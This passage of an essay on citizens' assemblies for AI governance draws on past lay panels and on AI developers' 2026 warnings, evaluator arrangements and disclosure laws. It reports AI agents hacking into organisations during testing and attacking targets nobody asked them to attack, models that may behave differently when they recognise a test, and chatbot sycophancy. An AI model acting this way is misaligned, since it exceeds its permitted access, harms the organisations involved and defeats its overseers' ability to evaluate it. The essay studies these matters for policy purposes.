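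Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. This comparison defends the draft's legitimacy, but it doesn't make the draft an accurate record of what people want. Nobody would correct the draft if the slower assemblies never met.

Chatbots could also influence the opinions they collect. In conversations of about ten minutes, the six chatbots that Hewitt and colleagues tested shifted opinion in much the same direction as deliberative polls. But the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on average, and the chatbots didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy is the reason, though they didn't test for it. In a group discussion, a Republican has to answer a Democrat who disagrees with him, while a chatbot may simply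 help him state his own view more clearly.

The standard in this comparison came partly from the industry. Six of the 12 topics were from Meta's 2023 forum, and one of the six chatbots used a Meta model. The match also held for topics from polls unrelated to Meta, so the result doesn't depend on Meta's forum. But a benchmark built from such a forum can't measure how a chatbot influences people on questions the forum didn't cover, such as whether to slow AI development.

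The six chatbots had very similar effects on opinion. This casts doubt on Landemore's hope that a debate between models would expose their biases, because models that lean the same way may disagree little. The chatbots were also not told to persuade anyone, and earlier experiments found larger effects when models were. A company could change a chatbot's instructions without participants noticing, so a consultation would need outside inspectors to read the instructions and test the model while people were using it.

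Replacing the participants with AI looks even less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The researchers used real participants' survey records to create 498 simulated citizens for each AI model they tested. The simulated citizens failed to match either the panel's opening opinions or how those opinions changed. Letting them debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each reason alone.

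### Should companies pay?

The main argument for company funding is that companies make the decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) took this view in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, where it announced its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote of "connecting the public to power". CIP planned to begin by asking people what worried them about AI's effects and how to test for those risks, so work with a company doesn't have to be limited to product features. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies can act faster than governments and across borders, and know more about the choices they face. They don't think this makes regulation unnecessary.

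It also matters what would happen without these projects. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that companies may overlook ethical problems for the sake of competition and profit. If Meta hadn't paid for its forums, there might not have been a better public version instead. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their data and many of their doubts, which is more than the governments in Aaronson and Moreno's study published for some of their consultations.

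The objection is that a company may value consultation chiefly because it makes people more accepting of AI. Rose, who works at IBM, expects public involvement to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". If organisers measure success that way, a panel that became more worried after studying the evidence would count as a failure, even if it was right to worry. Landemore and Tang's doubts about evaluators that companies engage apply equally to citizens' panels that companies convene.

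Company control of the agenda seems a bigger problem than company funding. Companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent group that includes their critics choose the questions and the dates. The companies would still supply evidence, and would have to give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Even a company that wants to keep control of its own forum could let participants add "don't sell this yet" to every list of options, and promise beforehand to publish how many people chose it.

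## Case histories: lay panels and interested experts on other technologies

In 1976 Harvard University wanted a new laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Most of the people who understood the technique best wanted to use it. But the city, not Harvard's scientists, chose the question and decided what to do with the answer, whereas AI companies that run their own forums do both themselves.

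### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In 1974 molecular biologists themselves called for a halt to certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, then issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory. Park and Thacher (1977) point out in *Dealing With Experts* that most of the panel that wrote the guidelines already used the technique or planned to, and that some of its advisers had commercial interests in it. Park and Thacher also had a side, since they were writing for the magazine of Science for the People, a left-wing group that had criticised the research from the start.

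At the city council's first hearing, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, demanded to know whether there was "zero risk of danger", which no scientist could honestly have promised. Councillor David Clem took the better approach of examining how the guidelines had come about. In recordings featured in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), he explains that he did so because he soon realised he couldn't evaluate the scientific risk. He told Maxine Singer of the NIH that people with a vested interest in an activity shouldn't also regulate it, an objection a layperson can judge without knowing any biology.

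The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended it. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on the danger to public health. The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had urged him to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists. He rejected that too, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any who hadn't already made up their minds.

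He chose a range of Cambridge residents, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor, a nun on the board of a local hospital and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The panel was not a mini-public in the strict sense, because its members were not drawn by lot, and it was not perfectly neutral. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes one member, the social scientist Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People. The original chair, also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

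The board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. According to Cambridge Day (2026), the members ran the board like a jury and listened to arguments from both sides. They wanted safety shown "beyond all reasonable doubt", which put the burden of proof on the scientists who wanted to do the work.

Krimsky's comments, which Park and Thacher printed, give some idea of what the members noticed. Scientists who called the research free of risk often had little hard data. They argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, or extrapolated a long way from a few results. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. People can raise such objections to the quality of an argument without being able to run the experiment.

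In January 1977 the board recommended letting the P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. Scientists would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survived outside the laboratory, and institutions would have to check whether organisms escaped. A new city committee would oversee the work. The rules would also cover privately funded research, which the NIH guidelines did not. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* praise from both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported it. Meselson's only reservation was that the bacteria rule was stricter than necessary. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* described how the council adopted the recommendations unanimously after Vellucci failed to get a complete ban.

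Fifty years later the decision looks good. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to the research anywhere, and 130 biotechnology companies hold permits to work in the city. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and Harvard eventually turned its planned laboratory into offices. A ban would have been a mistake, and the extra precautions were probably stricter than the danger required, although the board's later chair, Daniel Hayes, thought the bacteria rule would cause researchers little trouble.

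This is weaker evidence for lay judgement than it may seem. The good result doesn't show that the board estimated the risk correctly, because even if the chance of a serious accident had been 5%, there would most likely have been none. Most of the scientists who wanted the laboratory had also said that the research could proceed safely under the guidelines, so on the main question the board agreed with the interested experts, who turned out to be right. The board added a rule for private laboratories and a way to check that everyone complied.

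Some of the people who now praise the process also benefited from it. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), Clem credits the settled rules with making Cambridge the place for biotechnology companies to go. He became one of the main developers of the property they moved into. Phillip Sharp, who was in the audience in 1976, says the rules removed a lot of uncertainty for Biogen, the drug company he co-founded. The approval of Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, is more persuasive because he testified against the research and never started a company. He would have liked stronger rules but still calls them a step forward.

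### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In South Australia, a citizens' jury rejected the experts' plan to store other countries' used nuclear fuel. A royal commission led by the former state governor Kevin Scarce had reported in May 2016 that the state could make a great deal of money from it. The commission's consultants forecast revenue of A$257 billion and costs of A$145 billion over the life of the project. They had to assume a price because there was no established market. At half that price, revenue would have been about A$129 billion and the state would have lost money.

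Premier Jay Weatherill's state government took the plan to a jury of about 350 people, several times the size of a typical citizens' assembly. They met over three weekends in October and November 2016 to consider under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue it. About two-thirds didn't want to pursue it under any circumstances, and the rest would have pursued it on certain conditions.

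The jury's majority had several reasons, including the opposition of many Aboriginal people and doubts about whether the government could manage such a project. A prominent reason was distrust of the economic forecasts, which the jury's report called optimistic and based on unsubstantiated assumptions. Critics also pointed to the consultants' interests. Charles McCombie and Neil Chapman, whose firm had worked on the forecasts, were leading figures in an association that promotes shared international repositories for nuclear waste.

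People who believe in shared repositories can still forecast repository revenue accurately. But the consultants' interests and the untested price were both reasons to want a second forecast from somebody else. The jurors couldn't have rebuilt the financial model in six days, but they could see that the whole case depended on a number nobody had been able to check. In this respect they did what Clem had done in Cambridge.

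Supporters of the plan said the jury was badly run. Some complained that the choice of witnesses favoured the plan's opponents, who also had too much influence over the jurors. Others thought six days was far too short for a subject that had taken the royal commission more than a year, and that 350 people were too many for a proper discussion. People with strong feelings about nuclear waste were also more likely to accept an invitation to take part.

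The complaints about size and time seem fair. In a group that large, most members can't question a witness themselves, and a few end up drafting the text. It is harder to judge whether anyone swayed the jury, because that would require comparing the jurors with similar people who hadn't attended. The government that set up the jury wanted to keep exploring the plan, so at least the government doesn't seem to have steered the result.

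Distrust can also lead people to reject a good plan. If a forecast comes from someone with a stake, the natural response is to ask for an independent one. Answering "not under any circumstances" goes much further. Jurors who objected on moral grounds, or because Aboriginal communities had not consented, could reasonably go that far, but jurors who objected only to the numbers had less reason to.

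The opposition party withdrew its support within days of the verdict. Weatherill proposed a referendum but dropped the plan in 2017. The case shows that a lay panel can refuse to accept an official economic argument, even when its own government is interested in the project. We can't tell whether the jury's judgement was accurate, because nobody will find out whether the forecasts were right.

### The Large Hadron Collider

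No lay panel judged the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator switched on in 2008 at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. CERN published safety studies in 2003 and 2008. Five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN, wrote the 2008 study, and a committee of outside physicists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed it. Opponents sued, but a judge in Hawaii dismissed their case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the physics.

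The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays hit the Earth at energies as high as the collider's or higher, and that over billions of years they have produced far more such collisions than the collider ever will, without destroying the planet. Critics replied that anything a cosmic ray created would move so fast that it would fly straight through the Earth, whereas a black hole made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and that astronomers can see many of these stars that have survived.

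Almost everyone qualified to check the safety argument for CERN's collider was a physicist, and many physicists wanted the collider to run. At the Cambridge hearings, King had compared the NIH guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry, and a critic of CERN could have made a similar objection. The difference is that the physicists' evidence was public, so an astronomer with no connection to CERN could check it by counting white dwarfs.

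Even a sound-looking argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) discussed the collider in *Probing the Improbable*, and pointed out that the chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety study puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such study in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster when a study is flawed is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the study. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total risk. To reduce it, CERN would need people who were good at finding mistakes and had no reason to overlook them.

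*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) considers how low the total should be for AI. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, about one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

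By this standard, the collider in the example above is a borderline case, but AI isn't. Even the sceptical superforecasters in the 2022 tournament ended with a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, 38,000 times Price's limit. On his view, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. He thinks that people who are very dismissive, including experts, have rarely allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

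Price is persuasive about when a risk deserves attention. But his limit on acceptable risk doesn't account for benefits, such as the chance that AI would prevent an even greater danger. He considers the objection that his principle could prohibit almost anything if somebody imagines a large enough disaster, and replies that this isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people cite are far from tiny. That answers the objection about imagined disasters, but the choice of limit is still a value judgement.

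His main historical comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned against launching in the cold. Their managers backed them at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA's own engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was more like one in 100. A panel that heard only from the managers would have been badly misled about the danger.

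### Choosing and questioning witnesses

The presence of insiders among the critics seems to have helped most in Cambridge. Ruth Hubbard and Wald were biologists at Harvard. King, who worked with dangerous bacteria at MIT, told the council that "in our labs, people get sick". Park and Thacher consider opposing experts, including technicians, a major reason the board could question what Harvard and the NIH told it. Park and Thacher had an interest in saying so, but their account fits the theory of competing advisers, in which an opponent is most useful when she knows the facts. King also suffered for speaking out. He told Distillations that colleagues he knew well walked past him for years without saying hello.

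Sullivan's letter also allowed the board to hire scientific consultants, request laboratory designs, and ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, so it didn't have to rely on what witnesses volunteered. The newDemocracy Foundation, which recruited the South Australian jurors, usually asks jury members what they need to know and whom they would trust to tell them. That makes it harder for a convener to leave out an awkward witness. But it doesn't help much if members have never heard of the people they ought to call, so they also need some independent advice on whom to consider.

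Most organisers choose at least some of the witnesses themselves. Jennifer Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and Evidence in Deliberation*, studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. A board that included people with opposing views on wind power oversaw the process, so neither side controlled the evidence. But the researchers found that witnesses' roles were often unclear. Organisers may want one witness to explain the facts and another to argue for a position, but the expert explaining the facts often has a position too, and the advocate also presents facts. Jurors may then trust an advocate's claims as much as they would trust a neutral briefing.

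Organisers of an assembly on AI could ask each witness to separate what she has observed from what she recommends, and tell members who invited her and why. Declaring her interests isn't enough, since the experiments on disclosure found that it can make advice worse. Members also need time after she leaves to compare what she said with what her opponents said.

Some people would go further and put the opposing sides on the panel itself. *Turning Up the Heat* (Carolyn Hendriks, John Dryzek and Christian Hunold, 2007) compares forums of partisans with forums of ordinary citizens, using German cases on gene technology. The ordinary citizens were more willing to listen and reconsider. Partisans usually represent an organisation, and a delegate who changes her mind has to justify that to the organisation. This supports Sullivan's decision to keep both camps off the board in Cambridge.

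With only a few cases, the comparison can't separate the effect of partisanship from other differences between the forums. Partisans also know things that ordinary citizens don't, and an agreement between them may last longer because they have the power to obstruct it. Those are good reasons to question partisans as witnesses, or to negotiate with them afterwards, but not to give them a vote.

A panel's conclusions also need somebody to enforce them after it disbands. *The Cambridge Model* (Lipson, 2022) describes how the city's standing committee reviews the minutes of each laboratory's own safety committee and visits its premises. Applicants have to explain their work in person, and some had previously described it only to investors and fellow scientists. Lipson works for the city's public health department, so he is describing his own system, but his comparison with Boston supports his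 case. Boston had almost identical rules and let its committee lapse. When Boston University later wanted to build a laboratory for research on biological weapons defence, the university was able to restrict access to the details and largely dictate the terms of the debate.

Cambridge came close to the same failure. Scheffler found that the city accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and that by 1979 the committee had lost so many members that it could hardly function. Nobody seems to have noticed the repeal until 1980, when Biogen wanted to open a laboratory. The company then helped restore the rules because it preferred strict but settled regulations to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns.

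### Differences from AI

The Cambridge board could rely on opponents who knew nearly as much as the scientists they criticised. Recombinant DNA was an academic technique in 1976. Researchers published their methods, and a tenured professor could attack her own university's plans without losing her job. By contrast, the most advanced AI models belong to companies, which decide who can study them. An engineer who disagrees with her employer may have to resign before she can testify freely, and by then her knowledge is going out of date.

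The scientists also had less money at stake, though more than the public knew. King told Distillations that some of them were filing patents and looking for investors while defending the freedom of research. Even so, nobody in the room had a salary that depended on selling a recombinant DNA product at the time. Scheffler quotes the board's view that its broad membership kept sympathy for the scientists' careers and funding from ever becoming an issue. An assembly on AI might find it harder to keep such sympathy out if its members' pensions, or their region's jobs, depended on AI companies.

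Cambridge could also delay the research, because it had authority over public health within its borders and Harvard couldn't easily move. Even so, Councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists kept out of their laboratories would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. By contrast, a company can train an AI model in another country and immediately offer it to people in Cambridge. The board also spent months studying a technique that changed little in that time, whereas Google released four AI models within seven weeks in autumn 2026.

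Most importantly, scientists could test the danger from recombinant DNA in stages. They built weaker bacteria and tried some of the feared experiments in a highly secure laboratory, and the results were reassuring. The collider's physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence of safety. AI developers can test their current models, but they are trying to build more capable ones, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested. A panel that asked AI developers for evidence as good as the physicists' would probably find that none exists.

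## Documents: AI developers as witnesses, and the checks on them

Without evidence like the physicists', an assembly on AI would have to rely heavily on what developers tell it. In 2026 many developers publicly warned that AI was advancing too fast. Companies seldom say this about their own products, and people disagreed about whether the warnings were candour or marketing.

### The warnings of 2026

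On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the letter's main request, that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Notebookcheck explains that the signers wanted a way to slow down together later and to verify that everyone was doing so. They weren't asking anyone to stop yet. Two non-profits organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic then backed it as companies.

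The letter came a week after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into the systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face during testing. Signing was probably not very risky, since senior executives had signed too. Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. According to Eunews, he feared that competition pushes teams to skip oversight steps, and he described colleagues who shared his worries but had come to accept the race.

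Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within hours, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same commitment for OpenAI.

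The US government's response was hostile and somewhat confused. Austin reports that President Trump threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down, while his adviser David Sacks told them they were free to do so on their own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, also disagreed with the call. Nvidia earns more when companies race to build larger models, and Trump wants the United States to beat China, so an assembly should question people who dismiss the danger as closely as those who warn of it.

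### Candour or marketing?

In models of biased advice, a warning is most convincing when the listener knows that the speaker would rather reassure her. Nobody can be sure that this is true of AI companies. Slower development would presumably reduce their sales, which is a reason to give their warnings extra weight. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous can also be a way of praising it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that reactions to Amodei's essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy to complaining that it didn't go nearly far enough.

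Costly acts can help separate the two readings, but only if a company that didn't believe its own warning would avoid them. Suppose that delaying a model costs $3 billion in sales. If looking responsible brings back $1 billion, a company that privately thinks the danger is trivial won't delay, so a delay is good evidence of sincerity. If looking responsible brings back $5 billion, that company will delay too, so a delay is no evidence of sincerity.

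Anthropic announced a delay of this kind on 30 November, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei argued six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the company's shares rose by 15.9% that day. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so its owners gained well over $100 billion on paper.

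The delay may not have caused the rise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, points out that a major share index was adding the company at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The post's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. But Anthropic had also told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though its cost is much harder to estimate.

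Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is better evidence. Amodei later said the company probably gave up much of a lead of several months. But when Anthropic publicly called Mythos too dangerous for general release in April, it also advertised how capable the model was. OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra is harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The refusal is some evidence that the company will risk losing a powerful customer on principle, though the dispute wasn't about losing control of AI.

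Other parts of Anthropic's record support the sceptics. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. It also loosened a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safety precautions, including the warning signs that would trigger it, before building models that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic released a third-level model without defining those warning signs in detail. The company replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

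METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company that issued warnings mainly to impress investors would have been more likely to exaggerate its progress, while understating it fits a company that wanted to reassure the public or keep its progress from rivals.

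Even a large personal sacrifice is evidence only that a person means what he says. Coxon gave up his job, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

### What Anthropic wanted from Congress

Supporting a binding law can also go against a company's interests, if the law would restrict that company. Amodei called for a binding law in June, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On 16 October Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately in Congress. Six weeks later Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table compares the draft with the principles, using Tech Trenches, WPXI and Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*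 (2026). Its detail about licences comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked | A government agency |
| On what grounds | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The model passes a set level of capability without matching safeguards |
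| Who would test models | Evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| State laws | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States free to go further in most areas |

The draft poses a problem for anyone who believes Amodei's warnings. If a swarm of agents might soon take over the internet, the government would need to act before the danger was imminent. Critics said the draft would also override parts of SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

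But the October draft doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors either. Strict rules can do that because they cost smaller firms a larger share of their revenue. If testing, resident evaluators and compulsory waiting periods cost every leading developer $500 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 25% for one with $2 billion. A company with this aim would ask for demanding rules, and the draft was lenient. The November principles would suit that purpose better, although they would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. Lawfare notes that Amodei praises laws that exempt smaller companies, but start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them.

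The simplest explanation of the draft is that Anthropic wanted some regulation but preferred it light and the same in every state. It may also have offered what it thought a reluctant Congress would pass. The November principles can't settle this because they came after a public backlash, when asking for more had become easier. But one of them is hard to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new law, which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

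Better evidence will come when a strict bill has a real chance of passing. An assembly could ask each developer which clauses it would support, publish the answers, and later compare them with what the developers' lobbyists asked for. OpenAI's statement of 30 November would be less useful to members. The company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but according to Tech Trenches it proposed no threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

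### Who gets to study AI

Developers also influence what everyone else can know. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic because it saw results from models that the company hadn't released. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump. A careful academic with no ties to industry might therefore have given an assembly the wrong answer in October.

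Readers of METR's report still can't check its reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR accepts the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost any important discovery about how to build AI, and the company that benefits from secrecy decides when it applies.

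Industry's share of ordinary AI research has also grown. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Roughly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. An assembly looking for specialists who have never worked with a developer therefore has a shrinking group to choose from, although these figures don't show that the papers are biased.

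Outside testers can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. An organisation that needs a company's permission to do its main work has some reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that it can resist this pressure. Goodfire, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI, has a closer commercial connection. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

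Connections to AI developers can be hard to spot in policy writing too. The credits for Landemore and Tang's essay on a global assembly list Tang's fellowship at the Collective Intelligence Project, but a reader would have to learn elsewhere that this organisation has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The link doesn't discredit the proposal, which is hardly flattering to either company, but an assembly's organisers should ask witnesses who funds their institutions as well as who pays them.

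### When developers publish bad news

Developers reply that they also publish findings that embarrass them. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such disclosures. A company that cared only about its image would have little reason to search so many records and publish the result.

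The timing makes this somewhat less impressive, because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in nine days earlier and customers were probably wondering about other developers' models. Milgrom and Roberts's argument that silence looks bad would predict this. But Google disclosed only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face incident as just one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

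### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both promised outsiders "employee-like access", but their companies agreed to quite different terms. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk team does | Each assessor sees selected models, data and documents for an agreed task |
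| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and material outside the agreed task |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share most information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may interview approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

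CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that METR may publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes. The heavy cuts to METR's November report came under a separate, earlier arrangement, so they don't show how the new terms will work.

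OpenAI's critics say it has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

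Apollo's terms illustrate what an assembly could and couldn't learn. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a safety test short. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Members would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was. They could still ask OpenAI's own witness about it in public.

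Time is another constraint. Before these agreements, METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face incident on site for only six days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Under the agreements, Apollo's six people will have four months and Transluce will have six weeks. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, which gives it a stake in the dispute, but most of the terms it objects to appear in the companies' own announcements.

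The developers still choose their evaluators and set the thresholds at which they must take extra precautions. Anthropic's safety policy sets one such threshold at "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, based on her colleagues' report and not an investigation of her own, she thought Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own assessment of where it stood. An evaluator with excellent access can tell the public that a company seems to have crossed its own threshold, but cannot make the company agree or adopt a safer threshold.

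These arrangements could give an assembly witnesses who have seen unreleased models but don't work for the developer. METR could tell members how fast Anthropic's models are improving and whether it thought the redactions were justified. Apollo could tell them whether it found signs that OpenAI's training had rewarded models for working against their developers. However, Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. An assembly would still have to rely on OpenAI's own account of that.

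### Reporting laws and whistleblowers

State laws make some disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws fall on leading developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a millionth of the value of a $1.3 trillion company.

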